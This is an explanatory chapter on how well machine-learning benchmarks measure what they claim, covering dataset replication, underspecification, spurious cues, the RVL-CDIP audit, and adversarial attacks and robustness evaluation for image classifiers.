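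*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to measure the link between scores and abilities by analysing many tests together. Psychologists do this for people using latent factor models, which assume that a few hidden abilities produce the correlations among many test scores. Applied to language models, the method tends to find one dominant factor that mostly tracks the number of weights, because larger models do better at almost everything. Computer scientists instead use scaling laws, which predict performance from size. This method doesn't account for measurement error, so quirks of particular tests can be counted as abilities.

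Kearns's alternative uses a model's size to help predict its abilities, and those abilities to predict its scores, allowing for error in each test. On results from the public OpenLLM Leaderboard, it fit the data better than a latent factor model, after a penalty for complexity. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis more accurately than the scaling-law method.

Predicting a score on a test that the analysis didn't use is an achievement, and more than most benchmark designers attempt. But the analysis can't show that a factor should be called "reasoning", which still requires an argument about what the tests measure. The analysis also removes only errors that vary from test to test. If a model's training data included many of the benchmarks, its scores on them would rise together, and researchers could mistake the rise for ability.

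### What happens on new test items

A direct way to check a benchmark is to rebuild it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals, and had crowd workers select them under nearly the same instructions. Every classifier did worse on the new set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent.

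Write $A_S$ for accuracy on the original test set $S$, and $A_D$ for expected accuracy under the distribution $D$ that it came from. With $S'$ and $D'$ for the new set and its distribution, the drop splits into three parts:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The first bracketed term measures how far researchers had fitted their models to the original test by using it for years to choose between designs. The second measures any difference between the two sources of images. The third is sampling error, which is at most about 1 percentage point for 10,000 images.

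Many researchers would have blamed repeated use of the test. In that case, the models with the highest original scores should have lost the most, since they came from the longest period of tuning. Instead the ranking barely changed, and across all the models the new accuracy closely followed

$$A_{S'} \approx 1.11\,A_S - 20.2$$

in percentage points. A 10-point lead on the old test thus became a lead of about 11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder, though they could not exclude a form of overfitting that costs every model the same amount.

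Small choices in collecting the images had a large effect on accuracy. For each image, the researchers recorded the share of crowd workers who agreed that it belonged to its class. They then built three test sets from the same pool of photographs and removed wrong labels by hand. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original in the set with 73 per cent agreement, 3.2 points below with 85 per cent, and 2.1 points above with 93 per cent.

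The set with the 11.8-point drop most closely matched the agreement rate of the original images, but only about ten workers had rated each new image, which made the rates noisy. When people select on a noisy measurement, some items qualify by luck, and their true values are worse than measured. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the rates again and corrected for this bias, which left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop unexplained. Wrong labels may explain some of that remainder, since Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new images are still mislabelled.

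The replication mostly showed the effect of distribution shift. The researchers carefully followed the original procedure, but their images came from a measurably different distribution, and an accuracy figure that was correct for the original source was about 11 points too high for the new one.

Language models show a similar pattern when researchers reword the questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing lowered accuracy but left the ranking of models largely unchanged. Its results also suggest that contamination may inflate scores more on older benchmarks.

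By November 2026, the evidence for familiarity was stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. Scores fell by 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points, or about 12 and 14 tasks. A changed requirement can make a task harder as well as less familiar, so the drops alone do not prove that models had learned the originals. But the study also found benchmark test sets in the training data of base models, the versions that developers later refine for use. We therefore cannot assume that the reassuring half of the ImageNet result still holds for recent language models, because a high score may reflect exposure to the test, and exposure can differ between developers.

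### Networks that the test cannot separate

The corner rule for stars and moons passed its test as easily as a program that compared shapes would have. In practice, a single training procedure can produce networks that differ in this way. To expose such differences, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same design of network on the same data many times, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They confirmed that the networks had almost equal held-out accuracy, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness.

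One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The table gives their average accuracy, and the standard deviation between copies, on the ordinary ImageNet test and on strongly altered versions of the same images.

| Images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
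| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Average accuracy fell from 75.9 per cent on the original images to 19.7 per cent on the pixelated ones. This is an ordinary effect of distribution shift, and it happened to every copy. The evidence of underspecification is how much the copies differed from one another. Their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the originals, and the range within two standard deviations of the average was about 15 to 24.5 per cent. Sampling error with 50,000 images is about 0.2 points, too small to explain this variation. A copy's accuracy on the original images also did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

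A larger network that had trained on far more images did much better on average, scoring 55.5 per cent on pixelated images. But its copies still varied by 0.8 points on pixelated images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 points on the original images. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. This comparison is less precise than the ImageNet result because it used only 287 pictures from the new camera.

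These findings are consistent with the stable rankings in the ImageNet replication. The classifiers in the replication ranged in accuracy from 21 to 83 per cent, and differences that large tend to carry over to similar images. The 50 copies, by contrast, had practically the same accuracy on the original test, so their scores were no useful basis for choosing between them.

A bigger test of the same kind would not help. Suppose that networks $N_1$ and $N_2$ have equal expected scores under the test distribution $D$. On $n$ items from $D$, the measured difference between them is

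$$\hat{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,s(x_i, N_1(x_i)) - s(x_i, N_2(x_i))\,\big]$$

As $n$ grows, $\hat{d}$ approaches the true difference under $D$, which is zero, so more items make the engineer surer that the networks are equally accurate on inputs from $D$. But the engineer needs to know the difference under some other distribution $D'$. That difference can take almost any value if $D'$ contains inputs that $D$ lacks. Equally accurate networks can also give different answers on the test itself. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16 per cent of the original images but made similar numbers of errors. They disagreed on 51 per cent of ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

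Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the best model for unfamiliar data without further assumptions. If nearly all the birds in a dataset appear against natural backgrounds, a network can label them by shape or by background and score the same. Another million such pictures would not distinguish the two methods, but a few hundred pictures of birds in city streets would. Someone would think to collect those pictures only if they knew that "bird" refers to the animal, not the scenery, and suspected that a network might be using the scenery.

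## Analyses of bias in the dataset

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on the task, such as the scenery in photographs of birds or the corner of the picture in the test on stars and moons. Someone who suspects a spurious cue needs separate experiments to find out whether the data contain it and whether a particular network depends on it, because a network does not necessarily use every cue in its training data.

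Let $c(x)$ be the value of the cue for input $x$, such as "natural background". A program that saw only the cue could do no better than give the commonest label for each value. Its accuracy would be

$$A_c = \sum_v P(c=v)\,\max_y P(y \mid c=v)$$

where $P(c=v)$ is the share of inputs with value $v$, and $P(y \mid c=v)$ is the share of those inputs that have label $y$. Suppose half the pictures show birds, and that 95 per cent of the birds and 10 per cent of the other subjects have a natural background. Going by background alone would then give the right label for 92.5 per cent of the pictures.

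That calculation describes the data and involves no network. To measure how far a network $N$ depends on the cue, an engineer makes a copy $x'$ of each input without the cue and compares the scores:

$$\Delta_c(N) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x, N(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s(x', N(x'))\big]$$

Because the cue is irrelevant to the task, $x$ and $x'$ have the same right answer. $A_c$ can be large while $\Delta_c(N)$ is close to zero.

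### Leaving out part of the input

Analysts often have no particular cue in mind. They can still use a partial-input baseline, a model given only part of each input, to see how far the labels can be predicted without the rest. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
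3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

If the task really requires the missing part, the new model should do little better than someone who always gives the commonest label.

The best-known results come from SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The premises are photo captions. Crowd workers read a caption and wrote a hypothesis for each label. Nobody should be able to tell the label of a hypothesis such as "Animals are outdoors" without seeing the caption.

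In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues predicted the label from the hypothesis alone with 67.0 per cent accuracy, about twice what guessing would give. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had left traces of the label in their wording. For example, someone who has to contradict a caption about a crowd might write that nobody is there, so "nobody" becomes a sign of contradiction. Feng and colleagues point out that reading the examples one by one does not reveal such patterns, because each sentence looks normal by itself. Their hypothesis-only model used BERT, a newer language model, and reached 70.1 per cent. A BERT model given both sentences reached 88.3 per cent.

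With a large language model, an analyst can test a dataset for bias by leaving part of the input out of the prompt, without training a model on the partial input. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer options from three multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer. The highest score was 58.5 per cent, on HellaSwag. People wrote that test's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which answers were right.

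But a model can also do well without seeing the question by inferring it from the answer options. Balepur and colleagues asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. They examined 43 science items on which one model chose the right option after guessing a question that one of the options could answer. The guessed question meant the same as the original in 42 per cent of these. Reconstructing a question takes some knowledge of the subject, so a high partial-input score does not always come from a superficial cue.

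### A cue that neither part contains

A low score can mislead too. Suppose the task is to decide whether a caption describes a photograph, and the data comes from two websites. Site A puts a white border around its photographs and ends its captions with a full stop. Site B does neither. The dataset's builder makes matching pairs by keeping each photograph with its own caption, and mismatched pairs by combining a photograph from one site with a caption from the other.

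| Photograph | Caption | Label | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| White border | Full stop | Match | 25% |
| No border | No full stop | Match | 25% |
| White border | No full stop | No match | 25% |
| No border | Full stop | No match | 25% |

Half the photographs with a white border belong to matching pairs, and so do half of those without one. For a model given only the photograph, the border therefore gives $A_c = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, which is no better than chance. The full stop is equally useless to a model given only the caption. A program given both can get every pair right by checking whether the border and the full stop are both present or both absent, without using the content of the photograph or the words of the caption.

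Feng and colleagues built a three-label version by adding one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis in SNLI. Only the combination of the two words identified the label. A model given both sentences could therefore score 100 per cent from the code words, but they did not help a model given only one.

They also looked for such a cue in the original SNLI. When they gave the hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 per cent, equivalent to solving 15 per cent of the examples it had failed. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and the extra word was "camera". The model now correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in the training captions tend to smile at cameras. A camera makes a smile more likely, but a person could not properly infer the label from that word.

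A partial-input baseline that performs at chance is evidence only against cues that lie wholly within the part of the input it was given, and only if the model was capable of learning them.

### Taking the images away

To run a similar control on models that accept pictures, evaluators ask the questions without the pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports this control for a benchmark of 522 tasks, each about an image or a video. A typical task is to judge whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. The strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved 53.6 per cent of the tasks normally and 6.6 per cent without the images and videos (2.4 per cent of the image tasks and 11.7 per cent of the video tasks). Without them, it solved only four tasks on all three attempts, and its successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers, where guessing often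 works. Most of the model's score therefore depended on the images and videos.

In tests meant to require several images per question, the same control misses items that can be answered with only one. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked 32,688 items from 19 such benchmarks. After a preliminary filter, two AI models judged each item independently, and a person resolved their disagreements. The question alone was enough to answer 3.0 per cent of the items, and a single image was enough for another 21.2 per cent, so removing all the images would have exposed only the 3.0 per cent. These shares are approximate, since human reviewers agreed with the verdicts about 83 per cent of the time, as often as they agreed with one another.

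Cho and colleagues then tested how 23 openly available models behaved when all but one of the images were grey. They calculated

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{one}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{text}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{text}}}$$

where the three accuracies are for one visible image, no visible images ("text") and all of them. A value of 1 means that one image helps as much as the full set. The median was 0.78 on items that the audit had rejected because one image or the question was enough, and 0.18 on items that it had kept.

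Models seemed to rely on one image even for items that needed several. For three models that Cho and colleagues examined closely, 75 to 85 per cent of wrong answers matched an answer the same model gave when shown only one of the images. Wrong options picked at random would have matched about half the time. The video tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* could have a similar weakness, because removing a whole video does not show whether one frame would have been enough.

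### Telling datasets apart

Photographs are hard to divide into parts, so computer vision researchers have used another test for bias. In 2011 Torralba and Efros trained a program to name which of 12 image collections a picture came from. It did much better than chance, which would not have been possible if every collection were a fair sample of the visual world. They also found that a program trained to recognise objects in one collection often did poorly on another.

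Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three much larger collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. They trained a network to identify which collection an image came from, using a million images from each, and tested it on another 10,000 from each. It classified 84.7 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 per cent. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone. Accuracy on new images from these sets was about 33 per cent, as expected when the sets have no systematic differences.

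The result does not show which differences the network used. To test for faint technical traces, such as those left by image compression, Liu and He blurred or shrank the images, added noise, or altered the colours. Accuracy stayed at 68 per cent or higher, so they concluded that the network was using more than such traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that interpretation. The collections contain images of different sizes, which software has to resize before a network can process them. Resizing leaves subtle marks that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on the same task, reaching 84 to 87 per cent accuracy, and then gave them computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. Of 1,000 textures that were originally 100 pixels square, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp.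 When the textures were originally 640 pixels square, which is more typical of CC, the networks most often chose CC. In another experiment, the researchers shrank every image to 112 pixels and enlarged it to 224 to weaken the marks. Accuracy fell to between 68 and 72 per cent.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the images into three groups by content, using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. They found that the groups matched the collections for only 47 per cent of the images and concluded that the collections differ much less in content than the earlier results suggested. Their evidence that networks use traces of resizing is strong, but this conclusion is less secure. Automatic grouping tends to separate images by their largest differences, perhaps people versus landscapes, so it can miss a difference between collections that contain the same subjects in different proportions.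 A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features identified the right collection 66.9 per cent of the time, so either the collections differ noticeably in content or the features still carry traces of image size.

An engineer can use dataset classification to check whether two sources of inputs differ, such as a test set and the images from a new camera. High accuracy shows that they differ, but not that the difference matters. The difference matters a great deal if the source is also related to the label. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite a study that identified which dataset a brain scan came from with 71.5 per cent accuracy. If most of the patients with a disease came from one hospital, a network could appear to diagnose the disease by recognising that hospital's scanner.

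### Finding out whether a model uses the cue

These tests can all show that a dataset contains a shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model trained on SNLI uses it. They picked SNLI test examples that a simple model had got right, either from the hypothesis alone or by matching words and short phrases. They then rewrote the premise to change the correct label, keeping the hypothesis the same. In one example, the hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. They changed the premise from her walking the ox through a green field to the ox carrying her through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true instead of false.

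A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer before and after the edit. Srikanth and Rudinger made 300 such edits, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label, and tested a RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs. In five of the six groups, it gave the new correct label for 76 to 90 per cent of the examples. In the sixth, where the label changed from neutral to entailment, it did so for only 42 per cent, a clear weakness even with only 50 examples. The average over all six groups was 73 per cent, so the model usually used the premise, although it could have learned from its training data to do well without it.

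Another approach is to build a test set in which the cue points to the wrong answer. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues did this with HANS, a test for the same task as SNLI. A hypothesis that reuses the words of the premise is often true, so a network might learn to answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap. HANS includes pairs for which that rule fails, such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Networks of the time, including BERT, did very badly on these pairs. A score well below chance is especially strong evidence that a network relies on the cue, because a network that was guessing would sometimes be right.

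Engineers can also delete the cue and see whether accuracy falls, which is the comparison in $\Delta_c(N)$. But deletion can also remove useful information or produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Engineers face the same difficulty when they switch off internal parts of a network. To check the edited inputs, they can test them on models that never trained on the dataset and so could not have learned its cues. If those models do as well on the edited inputs as on the originals, the edited inputs are probably no harder.

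### The codes in RVL-CDIP

In October 2026 an unusually thorough audit applied this safeguard to RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into 16 types, such as letter, invoice and résumé. Its 400,000 pages, including 320,000 for training and 40,000 for testing, all come from an archive that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. The best published accuracy is 98.8 per cent.

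During the lawsuits, the parties stamped identification codes on the documents to keep track of them. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found a code on 92 per cent of a sample of 11,200 pages. A code does not determine a document's type, but documents with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type, perhaps because companies had filed them together. About 99.9 per cent of the codes on handwritten documents begin with the digit 5. Larson and Leach trained a classifier only on features of the codes, such as their position, format and number. It correctly identified the type of 69 per cent of the test pages, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing.

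To find out whether other models depended on the codes, they painted over them in white on the test pages.

| Models | Change in accuracy without the codes |
|---|---|
| Donut, as its developers released it | −11.0 points |
| DocXClassifier, as its developers released it | −0.9 points |
| Seven networks that read the page image | −3.1 to −4.8 points |
| Two networks that read the page's text | −1.4 and −1.8 points |
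| Two networks that also use the page's layout | −1.5 and −2.1 points |
| Five models that never trained on RVL-CDIP | +0.3 to +1.8 points |

The five models in the last row are the control. They did slightly better without the codes, which suggests that erasing the codes does not make the pages harder to classify. One of the five lost 0.6 points when given page images instead of text, but only because of folder covers, where the code is sometimes almost the only thing printed. The losses in the other rows therefore reflect what the models had learned from the codes.

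The 11-point loss that Larson and Leach report in their abstract is for one model, Donut, and every other model lost less than half as much. The codes alone were enough for 69 per cent accuracy, yet most networks lost fewer than five points without them, so a cue's presence in the data does not establish how much a network uses it. When the image networks were trained on pages without codes, they were only 0.5 to 1.0 points less accurate than before, so other features of the page could largely replace the codes.

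### Wrong labels and repeated pages

The audit also covered the labels. RVL-CDIP's makers never published definitions of the 16 types, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, and seven student volunteers checked all 400,000 pages over about two years. They judged 10.5 per cent of the pages to be mislabelled. About half of these fitted none of the types, and most of the rest belonged to a different type or to more than one. The overall error rate depends on how the new definitions separate similar types. The rate for résumés was 1.5 per cent, and the rate for letters was 31.3 per cent because the reviewers considered many of them to be memos.

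Many of the errors follow a pattern, so networks can learn them. In the test set, 3,677 pages have a label that does not fit. A model with 98.8 per cent accuracy differs from the test labels on only 480 pages, so it must have reproduced at least 87 per cent of these ill-fitting labels. Larson and Leach observed this directly in LayoutLMv3, a network that uses text, layout and image. On the 1,166 test pages for which the reviewers had found a better label, it predicted the old label 76 per cent of the time and the better one 16 per cent. Software that detects errors by comparing labels with a trained network's predictions found fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels, because the network had learned the same mistakes.

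Erasing the codes lowered the image networks' scores by 12 to 18 points on the test pages that had no settled correct label, and by 2 to 4 points on the rest. The pages without a settled label make up only 9 per cent of the test set, so they account for about a third of the total loss. Larson and Leach write that most of the effect falls on these pages, which is true only of the effect per page.

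At least 35.2 per cent of the test pages in RVL-CDIP had a near-copy in the training set, which is a form of contamination. Some copies were second scans of the same page, and others were the same printed form with different entries. Models trained on RVL-CDIP were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on the test pages without a detected copy than on the full test set. Most models that had never trained on it were about equally accurate on both.

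### Repairing everything at once

Larson and Leach retrained 13 models to measure the effect of the three repairs, first separately and then together. They corrected the labels where they could and dropped the pages where they could not, removed the codes from the training and test pages, and left out the test pages with near-copies. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the models.

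| Model | Labels only | Codes only | Copies only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image) | +3.5 | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.9 |
| BERT (text) | +3.3 | −0.9 | −3.0 | +1.1 |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout and image) | +2.7 | −0.3 | −1.8 | +1.7 |
| Linear classifier (text and image features) | +4.0 | −0.3 | −2.5 | +2.9 |

With all three repairs, each of the 13 models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher. The codes and copies had been raising the scores, but the wrong labels had been lowering them by more. Scores on a seriously flawed dataset are therefore not necessarily too high.

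The effects are also not additive. AlexNet's separate changes sum to −0.8, but the three repairs together gave +0.9. One reason is that wrong labels are more common among the pages without copies, at 13.1 per cent against 9.4 per cent. Those labels caused some of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from removing the copies, and correcting them recovered it.

Part of the gain comes from an easier test, since the repaired version has only 23,132 pages and omits those that fitted no type or more than one. The gain also applies only to models trained on repaired data. Donut, which Larson and Leach did not retrain, scored 86.0 per cent on the repaired test, down from 95.2.

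### Documents from other sources

Even after these repairs, every page comes from one industry's archive. Larson and Leach therefore collected 1,002 documents from elsewhere, most of them more recent and many of them never on paper. They kept only clear examples, which covered 12 of the 16 types. Models trained on RVL-CDIP to classify page images were 16 to 28 points less accurate on these documents than on the original test. The paper's abstract gives this range too. Its list of contributions gives 14 to 28, but the smallest drop in the detailed results was Donut's 16.3 points. The two networks that read only text lost about 4 and 6 points.

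The original test was also a poor guide to which model would do best on the new documents. SigLIP 2, a general-purpose model never trained on RVL-CDIP, scored 54.0 per cent on the original test but 93.1 per cent on the new documents, where it outscored every image network trained on RVL-CDIP.

Training the image networks on pages without codes did not recover the accuracy they lost on the new documents, which have no codes. Their accuracy there changed by between −3.4 and +0.2 points. Correcting the training labels increased it by 10 to 16 points. For LayoutLMv3, the same correction raised accuracy by 2.7 points on the benchmark's own test and by 13.4 points on the new documents, from 83.7 to 97.2 per cent. Almost all of that gain came from handwritten pages, fewer than a third of which LayoutLMv3 had recognised before the correction.

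## Searching for small input changes that cause errors

An adversarial attack starts from a trained network and an input that it classifies correctly, rather than from the data, as tests for dataset bias do. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to that input that makes the network's answer wrong. In a photograph, the change is often too faint for a person to see.

### The allowed changes and the goal

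To define an attack, a tester has to state which changes are allowed and what counts as success. Most research on images sets a limit, $\epsilon$, on how much each number in the input may change. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. If those numbers run from 0 to 1, the usual limit is 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the range. Another common rule limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change.

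The goal may be any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer such as "cat". The definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use covers the case where any wrong answer will do. Let $g_k(x)$ be the network's score for class $k$ on input $x$, and let $c$ be the correct class. The attack succeeds if it produces a change $\delta$ such that

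$$\arg\max_k\, g_k(x+\delta) \neq c, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

A class other than $c$ now has the highest score, no number in the picture has changed by more than $\epsilon$, and the picture is still valid, with $d$ numbers between 0 and 1.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how a change of 3 per cent can matter. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. A change $\delta$ shifts the total by

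$$w\cdot(x+\delta) - w\cdot x = \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

To raise the total as much as possible, the attacker moves every input up by $\epsilon$ if its weight is positive and down by $\epsilon$ if its weight is negative. Each term then equals $\epsilon|w_i|$, so the shift is

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

With 3,072 inputs and a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72. Multiplying by 8/255 gives a shift of about 0.96. The attacker can therefore change the answer for any picture whose total is less than 0.96 from the threshold, unless some of the picture's values are too close to 0 or 1 to move the full distance.

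Random changes of the same size have far less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down, most of the terms cancel. With every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01, the typical shift is $\epsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.017. The worst change causes a shift about 55 times as large as a typical random one, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

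*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) applies this argument to neural networks, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient lists how fast the loss, a measure of error, rises as each input number increases. In a single step, the attack adds $\epsilon$ to each input number whose gradient entry is positive and subtracts $\epsilon$ from each whose entry is negative. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

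The paper attributes this weakness to networks behaving too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation on networks made of many linear pieces. An image and its attacked version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries between pieces than a path in a random direction. So the explanation cannot be exactly right, but a looser version may still hold. A function with many small bends can be close to a straight line overall, and many small shifts can add up even if the function is not exactly linear.

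### Projected gradient descent

Because a network is not linear, the best direction changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most widely used attack, therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the direction each time. With a limit of $\epsilon$ on each number and a step size of $\alpha$, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the allowed changes.
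2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in the current image.
3. Move each number by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a number is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 1, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the network's answer is wrong.

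As a formula, with $P$ for the projection and $L$ for the loss,

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, c)\big)\Big)$$

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used $\epsilon = 8/255$, $\alpha = 2/255$ and ten steps, which are typical settings for CIFAR-10. With these settings, a colour value of 100 out of 255 could rise to 108 in four steps and would stay there until the gradient changed sign, when it would drop back to 106. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead lowers the loss for that class.

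### One success and how often it would happen

A successful attack is a counterexample to the claim that the network is right on every allowed variation of the input, but only if the change should not alter the right answer. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a change of 8/255. But if an attacker is allowed to repaint a few pixels completely, they could remove the decimal point from a scanned invoice, and a network that then read a different amount would be correct.

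The success does not show how often such inputs occur. An engineer who wants to know that can measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that the answer stays right under a random change:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[N(x+\delta) = c\big]$$

The engineer has to choose the distribution of $\delta$, for example uniform noise up to some size. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of robustness on 229 networks. The table shows two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally and the other adversarially, on images attacked with PGD. The attack column uses AutoAttack, which combines four methods.

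| Training | Right on original images | Right after attack | Still right with noise up to 0.03 | Still right with noise up to 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 76.19% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% |

The attack defeated the ordinary network on every image, yet random noise up to 0.03, close to 8/255, changed few of its right answers. Inputs that the network gets wrong therefore exist near every image, but they are a small share of the nearby inputs. The attack result is the relevant one when someone might search for the worst case, for example to get past a filter. For camera sensor noise, the random-noise result is more relevant.

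Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", but their noise percentages cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise. Multiplying these percentages by the accuracy on original images gives the share of all images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise. With noise up to 0.03, this share is 92.6 per cent for the ordinary network and 83.5 per cent for the adversarially trained one. At 0.08, the adversarially trained network does better, with 82.1 per cent against 72.3 per cent. An engineer who expects only slight random noise would therefore do better with the ordinary network.

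### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack of a stated size. The true figure for a test set would count an input only if every allowed change leaves the answer right:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ s\big(x_i+\delta,\ N(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, and $s$ scores each output 1 or 0, as before. An attack tries only some of the changes in $\Delta$, so it can miss one that causes an error. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on $R$, and a weak attack gives a high bound.

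A network can make an attack weak without being any more robust. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Croce and Hein trace one cause to the loss that PGD usually maximises. A network turns its scores $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the loss is $-\log p_c$. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$-(1-p_c)\,\nabla_x z_c + \sum_{i\neq c} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $1-p_c$ and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient. For example, if the correct class has a score of 5 and the only other class has a score of 0, the correct class has a probability of 0.993. Multiplying every score by 100 never changes which class scores highest, so the network makes the same mistakes. But the other class's probability falls to about $10^{-217}$, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that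 networks commonly use. The computed gradient is therefore zero, and PGD has no direction to move in.

Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 network, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. They also proposed a loss that scaling cannot affect:

$$-\,\frac{z_c - \max_{i\neq c} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the denominator is the highest score overall minus the third-highest. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both by 100, so the ratio stays the same.

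AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD, one with the usual loss and one with the new loss, and both adjust their own step size. It adds FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly for four CIFAR-10 networks. Each network is identified by the first author and year of the paper that proposed it.

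| Network | No attack | Published robust accuracy | All four attacks | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, 2018 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 |
| Atzmon, 2019 | 81.30 | 43.17 | 40.22 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 |
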